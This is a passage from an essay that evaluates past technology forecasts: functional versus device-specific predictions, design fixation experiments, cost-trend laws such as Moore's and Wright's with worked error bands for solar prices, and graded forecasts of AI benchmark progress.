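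None of these functions specifies glass, plastic or wood, but they do rule out some designs. A square cup, for example, is awkward to hold and tends to spill at the corners. A functional description can therefore define success precisely while leaving the design open.

The heart-scan forecast shows why the choice of verb and object matters. If the function is "picture the coronary arteries without entering the body", CT angiography does this and SPECT does not. If it is "find out whether the heart muscle is short of blood", SPECT does this and already did in 2001. If the panel had written down one of these functions, later judges would have known which methods to count.

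Apreda and colleagues think that following functions also makes replacements easier to foresee. In the usual S-curve model, a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off until a new one overtakes it. A forecaster who studies a single device sees only that its progress is slowing, but one who follows its function can compare different kinds of devices that might replace it. They concede that the S-curve model is poor at predicting when the switch will come, and their own method has not been shown to do better.

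### The Tuscan medical-device exercise

The same researchers have also graded forecasts about the medical-device industry. In 2010 and 2011 the regional government of Tuscany commissioned a study of the industry to guide its research spending. Five senior experts and about forty managers, entrepreneurs, officials and others discussed 19 promising technologies, which the analysts mapped by function. In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight* (2019), Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues compared the findings of an exercise on the same industry, apparently this one, with what had happened five years later. They found both false positives, technologies that did worse than the experts expected, and false negatives, which did better. They attribute these errors to cognitive and motivational biases, which they trace to the experts' inability to reason systematically in functional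 terms.

One example in the 2016 paper is high-intensity focused ultrasound, which destroys tumours by heating them with sound waves. Supporters claimed in 2010 that it would suit a large number of cancers. Patent counts at the time already looked like those of a technology in decline, and doctors outside the study pointed to damage to surrounding tissue. By 2016 doctors were using it on far fewer kinds of tumour than supporters had claimed. When the researchers asked again in June 2016, the experts said recent work had solved some of the problems, so this false positive may partly be a timing error.

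Text-mining software provided an example in the other direction. The researchers extracted technical terms from 6,107 patents granted or filed between 2000 and 2010, then removed terms common in ordinary writing and those already present in 2004–05. "Bone age" stood out among the remaining terms, alongside "ultrasound", "measure", "wrist" and "premature". Readers without medical training could work out from these words that inventors were using ultrasound instead of X-rays to measure how mature a child's bones are. The software also found technologies that the experts had not known about or had forgotten to mention.

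Finding an overlooked device early is useful, but the experts may have lost little by leaving ultrasound out, since doctors still mostly judge bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Apreda and colleagues wrote in 2016 that later events had confirmed their main predictions, but they gave no score, and a company spun off from the University of Pisa, where Apreda worked, had invested in automating the method.

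Their explanation of the experts' errors is also hard to test with this material. Focused ultrasound failed to spread because of how the device behaved in the body, and an expert thinking only about the function "destroy a tumour without cutting" could easily have missed that. Functional analysts do list a device's harmful functions, but they have to study the device to do so. Nobody seems to have run a direct test, which would train only one of two panels to describe functions, ask both about the same technologies, and grade their answers.

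### Gilfillan's advice and Gilfillan's list

The advice to forecast functions is much older than these studies. Ballandonne (2017) records in *On Geniuses and Heroes* that the American sociologist S. C. Gilfillan titled his 1920 master's thesis "Successful Social Prophecy in the Past". In later writings on predicting inventions, Gilfillan argued that inventors can usually meet a need in several ways, so it is safer to predict that someone will meet the need than to predict the device.

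Gilfillan also described something close to anchoring on current mechanisms. In *Invention and the Patent System*, a study for a committee of the US Congress, Gilfillan (1964) gave the mixed effect of knowledge as a principal reason why inventing is hard. Inventors need knowledge, but it also leads "the mind along stale paths".

The same study shows how hard the advice is to follow. Gilfillan listed fundamental inventions that nobody was funding properly, among them a newspaper printed in the home by radio, a voice-operated typewriter and a machine for reading print. Each description ties a function to a machine of the time. Phones and computers now deliver news, take dictation and read printed text, with no typewriter and usually no paper. Members of the RAND panel imagined the home-printed newspaper in the same year, so more than one good forecaster assumed that news would come on paper.

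Gilfillan's theory of invention does not fit well with the advice to leave the mechanism open. Ballandonne quotes him as holding that important inventions evolve "by petty accretions", and Gilfillan's history of the ship traces small changes, with few revolutions. If technology usually changes this way, a forecaster who names the current device and expects it to improve will often be right. Silicon chips and two-stage rockets both followed this pattern. The advice matters most where several devices compete for the same job, as with heart scans.

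### Experiments on design fixation

If familiar devices narrow what forecasters imagine, they might also narrow what inventors imagine, an effect psychologists call design fixation. David Jansson and Steven Smith ran the first experiments on it in 1991. They asked designers for ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws. Those who had seen the picture tended to reproduce its features, including ones that violated the design requirements, even when told to avoid them.

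Experience does not remove the effect. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues tested 31 people at a workshop on design research, most of them engineering professors. They asked each person to think of as many devices as possible for shelling peanuts without mains electricity in places such as Haiti and West Africa. Nine people got only the problem. Another 12 also saw an example, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells without separating out the nuts. The remaining ten got the problem, the example, a short description of the functions required, a list of analogies, a list of energy sources and a rough calculation.

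After 45 minutes, the people who had seen only the example had fewer ideas than those given the bare problem. They also reused more of the example's features and proposed petrol engines more often, although the press was too complex and expensive for the setting. The extra material reduced the copying, though most of the differences between that group and the example-only group fell just short of statistical significance (p-values of 0.08 to 0.09). Participants were only partly aware that the example influenced them.

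This is the closest thing to an experimental test of the advice to think in functions, and it gives modest support. People received the functional description along with three other aids, so the description may have contributed little to the result. The list of energy sources is an obvious alternative explanation, since it told people directly what else could power the machine.

A later reanalysis weakens one standard measure of fixation, the number of ideas participants produce. Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018), in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, suspected that people who see a detailed example draw their own ideas in more detail and so run out of time sooner. In two of the three earlier experiments they reanalysed, participants who had seen no example produced more ideas overall and more text-only ideas, while those who had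 seen one produced more elaborate ideas. Having fewer ideas may therefore partly reflect slower drawing. Slower drawing does not explain the copied features, which are better evidence for fixation.

Telling people about design fixation may reduce it. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave 12 teams of master's students three of Jansson and Smith's problems. Teams that had first learned about fixation copied fewer features than the control teams (p = 0.025).

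These experiments show that seeing a device influences the devices people think of next. Forecasters, unlike the designers in the experiments, may have months rather than minutes and can consult others. They are also asked for what is likely rather than what is new, so staying close to existing devices may be sound judgment. Forecasting most resembles the experimental task when a panel is listing candidate technologies. Linsey and colleagues cite a suggestion by Purcell and Gero that people fixate more readily on examples that use the principles of their own discipline. That would fit the case of a panel without an interventional cardiologist that did not think of replacing valves by catheter, although missing expertise explains the omission just as well.

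### Bias in expert surveys

Reviews of expert surveys list several biases that could produce the same errors. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, separate biases that affect a panellist's first answer from those that act in later rounds. Framing (the effect of how a question is worded), anchoring and the desirability bias affect the first answer. In later rounds, some panellists drift towards the majority (the bandwagon effect), while others cling to their original view. Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni (2020), in *Expert biases in technology foresight*, cover a similar range and add examples of how each bias could distort a study. Both reviews propose changes to study design, but neither measures how often anchoring led a panel to name the wrong device.

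Framing may be the most relevant of these to mechanism, because whoever writes the questionnaire can specify the mechanism in advance, as in the Delphi question about using chemicals to regrow limbs.

Desirability bias is a serious alternative to anchoring as an explanation. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants systematically gave higher probabilities to futures they wanted, and lower ones to futures they did not want, than to neutral ones. In principle, the two biases should have different effects. Patients want to avoid the catheter whichever scanner is used, so desirability bias should raise the estimated probability that some scanner will make it unnecessary. Anchoring should raise the share of that probability assigned to the familiar device. If a panel rates only the device, its single number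 cannot separate the two effects, so either could have produced the 100% rating for MRI.

### The objection that functional forecasts are merely vaguer

A critic could object that forecasts of function look better only because they claim less. Some non-invasive scan is at least as likely to replace the catheter as an MRI scan in particular. Rewording the 2001 forecast after the event would raise the panels' score from 15 to 16 out of 17, but the panels would have shown no more foresight. A forecaster could avoid error in the same way by predicting only that "doctors will have better ways of examining hearts".

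The critic is right that a higher hit rate proves nothing here, and this also applies to the ability statements in Kott and Perconti's list. But the objection is to dropping the mechanism, and a forecaster can state a function and still give a probability for each mechanism. Suppose that a second panel in 2001 had given a 90% chance that non-invasive imaging would replace the catheter and a 50% chance that, if so, MRI would be the method, which makes 45% for MRI overall. One common way to score probabilities is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so that lower scores are better. Treat the function as having arrived by another method:

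| | Function (happened) | MRI (did not happen) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel that was certain of MRI | (1 − 1)² = 0 | (1 − 0)² = 1 | 1.00 |
| Panel that split the claim | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.45 − 0)² ≈ 0.20 | 0.21 |

The second panel does much better, and it gave the reader more information than the first. But if MRI had replaced the catheter, the first panel, which was certain, would have scored 0, better than the second panel's score of about 0.31. So this kind of scoring does not reward a forecaster merely for hedging.

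Forecasts of function can also fail outright. The 2001 Alzheimer's panel gave two routes to preventing the disease with drugs a 40% chance each and a route to slowing it a 30% chance. If the routes were independent, there was a 75% chance that at least one would be in wide use by 2021, but none was. US regulators did not fully approve lecanemab, an antibody that slowed decline by about a quarter in its main trial, until 2023. The routes were probably not independent, since several relied on the same theory of the disease and all targeted the same slow, poorly understood illness. Having many possible mechanisms is a good reason for confidence in a function only if they would fail for different reasons.

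The Alzheimer's case also points to a stronger version of the objection, which is that forecasters often expect a function to be achieved because they have a mechanism in mind. The cardiovascular panel presumably expected the catheter to fall out of use because MRI was improving, and without MRI it might have had little basis for any date. Forecasters who leave the mechanism open still have to study several, including some outside their own specialities, to judge whether at least one is likely to work in time.

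Whether a functional forecast is useful depends on who uses it. Medicare's planners could have estimated demand for hospital beds and specialists from a forecast that fewer patients would need a catheter, whichever scan replaced it. That forecast could have passed the National Research Council committee's test of leading to better decisions. The planners would still have wanted to know the mechanism, in this case which scan, to estimate costs and risks, since CT and SPECT expose patients to radiation and MRI does not.

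A hospital choosing a scanner in 2001 most needed to know the mechanism, meaning which type of scanner would win. A forecast that non-invasive imaging would win would not have told the hospital's managers what to buy. The panel's forecast specified MRI, and it would have misled anyone who relied on it to buy an MRI machine for that purpose. An honest probability of 45% would have been a reason to lease the machine or wait.

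## Forecasts from cost and performance trends

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend, as Martino did with lamps, can make useful forecasts without choosing between rival devices. In Mullins's sample, the forecasters who extrapolated a series of measurements had the highest success rate, but they were answering different questions from the rest. Other researchers have run fairer tests by using every method to forecast the same numbers.

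### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, noticed that engineers were fitting steadily more transistors on each chip. Moore later put the pace at a doubling about every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any cost that falls by the same percentage every year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p(t) is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit after t years, and μ is the drift, which is negative if the cost is falling. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls about 9.5% a year.

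Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, had proposed in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane falls with the number that manufacturers have built so far:

c(x) = c(1) × x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production and w measures how strongly cost responds to it. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.322, every doubling cuts the cost by 20%, which is about the rate that Glenk, Meier and Reichelstein (2021), in *Cost Dynamics of Clean Energy Technologies*, give for solar modules.

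Cost depends only on time under Moore's law and only on cumulative production under Wright's law. Sahal showed in 1979 that the two laws coincide if production grows at a constant percentage rate g. Cumulative production is then x(0) × e^(gt), and under Wright's formula cost falls at the constant rate w × g, which is Moore's law. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology they examined, so the laws are hard to tell apart using past data.

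Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts if the growth rate of production changes. Solar production was doubling about every three years when Nagy and colleagues wrote. If each doubling cuts the price by 20%, the price falls by about 7% a year. If manufacturers sped up to a doubling every two years, the price would fall by nearly 11% a year under Wright's law but still by 7% under Moore's.

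A government that subsidises production to bring costs down is assuming that Wright's law describes cause and effect. The law's fit to the data alone does not justify this, because cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs may be raising production. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, use Wright's law but treat production as an easily measured stand-in for research and other effort, not as the direct cause of falling costs.

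### Forecasting years that have already happened

Nagy and colleagues collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer. Each record covered 10 to 39 years. They tested six forecasting formulas, including Moore's law, Wright's law, a law based on economies of scale, and combinations of these. For every possible starting year, they fitted each formula only to the earlier data and forecast every later year.

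Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. One combination of the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later confirmed that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them adds little reason for confidence in a forecast.

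Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, changed the way the line starts. An ordinary fitted line treats a bad year as a temporary departure, after which the cost returns to the line. They assumed instead that each year's surprise is permanent, which makes the logarithm of the cost, y, a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecast starts from the latest cost and adds the average drift for each year ahead. If the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m annual changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

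(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from shocks that have not happened yet, and nobody can reduce it. The term τ²/m comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year of the forecast but shrinks with a longer record. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of K, the ordinary yearly fluctuation:

| Years ahead | Record of 5 changes | Record of 16 changes | Record of 33 changes |
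|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. Most of the records were short, so they estimated each drift from only five changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to twenty years. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, probably because good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter for this persistence and set it to 0.63 to match the size of the errors. The formula then also matched how the errors grew across all twenty horizons, which is a better test because the parameter had been fitted to their size.

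In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than predicted. Few of the records are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead, so this bias may not be general, but it matters to anyone extending a cost curve decades into the future.

### A solar forecast with its error band

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules, the panels without their installation. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Over 33 annual changes the drift had been −0.10 and K had been 0.15. The forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is therefore

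0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15

With persistence included, the standard deviation of the log price at that horizon is about 1.03. Two standard deviations multiply or divide the price by e^2.07, or 7.9, so the 95% band runs from 2 cents to $1.18. There was about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

For 2025 the same calculation gives 25 cents a watt, with a band from 5 cents to $1.27. Chinese factories were selling modules for around ten cents a watt that year, or about seven cents in 2013 money, which is inside the band but well below the 25-cent forecast.

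Dividing an error by the drift of 0.10 a year converts it into years. One standard deviation at the 12-year horizon is 0.82, or about eight years of progress. The central forecast did not reach a price of seven cents until about 2038. So a forecast can be right about the trend and its uncertainty and still miss the date of a particular price by more than a decade.

Suppose someone had forecast in 2013 that solar modules would reach 25 cents in 2025. Under the rule that Fye and Mullins used, the price would have to reach that level within 3.6 years of 2025. Even if the random-walk model is exactly right, the chance of this is roughly 35%, which is also the average success rate in Mullins's sample. Solar prices are noisy, though. Transistor prices fell by about 40% a year with a K of 0.24, and the same calculation for a 12-year transistor forecast gives a chance of more than 80%.

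### Experts, models and the price of energy

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) studied six energy technologies for which they had both cost records and expert elicitations, which are structured interviews that draw out a probability range. They generated forecasts from past years using four models built on Moore's and Wright's laws, then compared the expert and model forecasts with costs in 2019.

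The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, though CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that some expert forecasts included it. The models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both kinds of forecast were too high for five of the six, so costs had fallen faster than either past data or experts suggested. The researchers think the probable cause was policy and market changes across the whole energy sector. They also warned against concluding that models are generally better than experts, since they had few technologies, all from one sector, and forecast horizons of ten years at most.

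Wind power shows that both expert judgment and trend extrapolation can miss a change in the pace of cost reduction. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) compares a 2015 survey of wind experts with what happened by 2019–20. Costs fell below even the experts' low estimate, an outcome they had given a 10% chance. Over those five years, each doubling of onshore wind capacity cut costs by an estimated 35–46%, two to four times the long-term rate, so extending the long-term curve would also have missed the drop. In a new survey in 2020, 140 experts predicted future costs about half as high as the 2015 group had.

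The largest misses came from the models that governments use to plan climate policy. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. After ten years, the average projection would leave 77% of the original cost, while the actual decline left 20%, so the average projection ended at almost four times the actual cost. Many of these models set a minimum cost, and solar costs have repeatedly fallen below those minimums.

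Modellers present such projections as what would happen under stated assumptions, so they are not quite forecasts, but that does not excuse a set of 2,905 in which the real outcome lies so far outside the range. Professional caution may partly explain the gap. Gambhir, who studies cost forecasting, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that fast.

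### How much solar power people would build

Planners also need to know how much of a technology people will install. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes projections of new solar capacity in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Mother Jones' *In 2002, the IEA Predicted Solar Was Going Nowhere* (2017) reproduces a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra in which every edition since 2002 projects that annual installations will level off almost at once. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point to the latest figure each year, then projected much the same flat line from there.

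The main scenario in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) 2018 outlook had annual solar additions declining to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added nearly seven times as much in 2025, 605 GW, according to the IEA figures in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Bloomberg New Energy Finance did foresee continued growth in a 2015 scenario, which pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* compares with the IEA's flat scenario from the same year.

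The agency's main scenario assumed only policies that governments had already announced, so it missed any support they introduced later. That explains some of the error, but not why the agency projected flat annual additions, since existing policies had been producing growth for years. Its short-range record is much better. In October 2025 it expected solar additions of nearly 600 GW for the year, as pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported. Its latest long-range scenarios are again close to the current level, averaging between 540 and 650 GW a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. This time the flat projection may be right. IEA's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* cuts the forecast for renewables in the United States by almost half, mainly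 because the government ended tax credits early and restricted projects on federal land.

Extending solar's growth curve produced the opposite error, a forecast that was too high. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for thirty years and supplied about 0.22% of the world's energy. If that growth continued while total energy use grew by 2.6% a year, solar would supply 20% of all energy by 2027. The same calculation gives about 11% for 2025. Solar actually supplied just over 8% of electricity that year, and electricity generation uses roughly 40% of the world's energy, so solar's share of all energy was nearer 3%. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production departs from an exponential curve more readily than cost does.

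Exponential growth in use has to slow eventually, so forecasters often fit an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then flattens at a ceiling. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, shows that the standard way of fitting these curves puts the ceiling too low, even when the data cover 30% of the rise. Early in the rise, curves with low and high ceilings look almost alike, so small irregularities in the data can change the estimated ceiling a lot.

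Wagenvoort then compiled 120 histories of technologies spreading, some of them centuries old, and found that most follow a similar lopsided S. A forecasting method built on that shape gives a median of about 80 petawatt-hours of solar energy a year by 2050, compared with 2.8 in 2025, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. The median for wind is about 5, below many of the targets in climate scenarios, so the method does not always give high forecasts for renewables. The solar range is too wide to help much in deciding how many power lines to build, but the narrower official forecasts were wrong.

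### What a curve contains about the mechanism

The history of computing is the best case for forecasting without a mechanism. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant et al., 2021) cites a chart that follows the trend in computing over 120 years, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Someone extending the curve in 1930 could have forecast cheaper computing without knowing about the transistor.

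However, Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved at an accelerating rate over the long run, so the 1930 forecaster would have expected too little improvement. They suggest treating Moore's law as an approximation that holds for fifty years at most.

A trend can also continue after it stops providing the benefit people wanted from it. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. The counts for the next four years all fell within the forecast range. But processor clock speeds had stopped rising in the mid-2000s, so a buyer who used the transistor curve to forecast speed would have overestimated it.

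Most cost curves assume a mechanism through the choice of what to measure. Farmer and Lafond's records are for products such as hard disk drives and photovoltaic modules. Extending the module curve assumes that panels turn light directly into electricity, but it doesn't assume a particular cell material or manufacturing method. A curve for the cost of electricity from any source wouldn't assume how the electricity is generated.

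The level of description matters because rival mechanisms can have very different cost curves. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the 1950s. By 2013 solar modules were about 2,330 times cheaper than in 1956, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. A forecaster who considered only the function, generating electricity without burning fuel, would have missed this difference. For decades, forecasters who did study nuclear power underestimated its future cost in the United States by a factor of about three.

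With a cost curve for each competing technology, the method can forecast which mechanism will win. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. The central forecasts cross after ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 years, in 2024, and the error formula gives the probability that solar is cheaper at any other date. The hospital choosing between MRI and CT scanners in 2001 could have used a similar method if comparable records had been kept for both.

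*From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study, finds that launch costs have followed Wright's law closely, but with a faster decline since about 2010, when SpaceX began flying the Falcon 9. Its central forecast is that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $1,600 by 2030 and $300 by 2040. With payload growing at the assumed 13.3% a year, costs would have to fall by around 60% for every doubling, three times the rate for solar modules. That slope comes from about fifteen years in which one company changed how rockets work. The forecast therefore depends on SpaceX's reusable designs, although the formula has no term for them.

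### Selected records and broken trends

The tests of these methods leave out many technologies that did not improve. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. They chose which to drop using the whole cost record, but a forecaster partway through that period would have had only the earlier data. Way and colleagues write that inflation-adjusted costs stay roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. The error bands therefore apply to technologies with an established decline in cost, and are of little use for predicting whether a new technology's costs will fall.

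The sample is also narrow. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and the main source for the chemicals is a 1972 book from the Boston Consulting Group. Its records stop just before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of the raw materials for plastics. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed half the technologies at random, but a random half would still be mostly chemicals.

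The tests are also not independent of one another. J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote three of the main studies and supervised Wagenvoort's thesis, and Way worked on two of the studies. Lafond's chapter *Forecasting Technological Progress*, in a 2025 Santa Fe Institute volume, brings together a decade of this work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. The main database is public, so others could check the results on technologies that the group did not choose.

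Forecasters can sometimes find out why a trend will end by studying its mechanism. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), McNerney and colleagues separated the cost of coal power into its parts. The cost of building plants fell until about 1980 and then rose. Fuel made up about 40% of the total, and the price of coal has shown no downward trend in 150 years. Because fuel was such a large share, the total cost could not keep falling for long.

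The same kind of reasoning produced the solar cost floors, which were wrong. The coal and solar cases suggest that looking for a limit helps when the limit is a measured component that has not improved for a century, but misleads when it is only a modeller's idea of how cheap something can get. Gambhir and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly that forecasters should link cost projections to research on innovation systems, so that their estimates account for the detailed processes it describes.

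The curves are least useful for young technologies, because the τ²/m term is larger when the record is short. A six-year record gives a ten-year error about twice as large as a 34-year record does, and forecasters who extend measures of AI capability often have records that short. The form of the law is also less certain for young technologies. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, finds that forecasts with the same learning rate differ materially depending on whether the modeller assumes that experience with one design, or in one country, lowers costs in the others.

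Knowledge of the mechanism can substitute for a missing cost record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who ask experts how complex a device is and how much it must be adapted for each customer. They then look up how fast costs have fallen for devices with similar ratings. For solar, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The same experts do poorly when asked for the cost directly.

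## AI forecasts with dates or probabilities, checked

Extending a cost curve requires data on past costs. For most of AI's history, nobody had a comparable record of what machines could do, so people who put a date on human-level AI relied on judgment. More recently, developers have published scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, which let graders check a forecast within a year or two.

### Dates for human-level AI, 1950–2012

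Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with advanced AI, collected 257 AI predictions made since 1950, when Alan Turing predicted that computers would have a 30% pass rate by 2000 on the test now named after him. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year by which the forecaster gave such a machine a 50% chance of existing.

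The dates disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But 34 of the 95 lay between 16 and 25 years after the day of the forecast, and the 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. A forecaster in 1965 and one in 2005 knew very different things about computers. If both said "about twenty years", they were probably not reasoning from what they knew. (Such a forecast will still come true eventually if people keep making it. Someone who said twenty years in 2010 was naming 2030.)

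The paper's often-cited finding that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable dates came from a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the two researchers had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, and they agree that they did. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had each been counted as an expert on one occasion and a non-expert on another. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by profession. Researchers working specifically on general AI put 54% of their dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The groups are small, but people who chose to work on general AI seem to have been more optimistic about it.

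Published dates probably lean early for a similar reason. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, unlike several better-known forecasters of the period. However, the database seems to count the whole survey as one prediction.

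### Test scores came sooner than forecast

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) gave probabilities, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers. Events had settled 38 of the 172 questions by the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). Both groups had underestimated AI on all four questions below. The percentages are the probabilities they gave to what happened.

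| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, because the rapid improvement of language models was behind all of them. The superforecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

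The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend. The formula had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

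*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier test with a similar result, based on forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

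People who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, asked its readers to predict where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses. The group expected unusually fast progress, with half the respondents predicting that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030.

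| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Slower |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Faster |
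| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Faster |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | Much faster |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Slower |

Some respondents' written reasons help explain the misses. On Cybench, some ignored the existing trend, and many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at security competitions might also be good at attacks. This reasoning about what would cause reported scores to rise made their forecasts worse. On revenue, many assumed that growth would continue at two to three times a year, but sales grew by about 4.8 times. A small part of the error came from the revenue figure in the questionnaire, which was several months old.

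Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued that a model would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI also raises the rating if a model gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat, and it raised the rating for that reason. This is a small, clear mechanism error, because respondents had ruled out one route to a high rating and neglected another.

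Forecasts made in 2025 for the end of 2026 again underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, graded his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had predicted scores on FrontierMath of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, and models reached 53% a year before that. Most other members of the panel for which Todd made these forecasts had expected lower scores.

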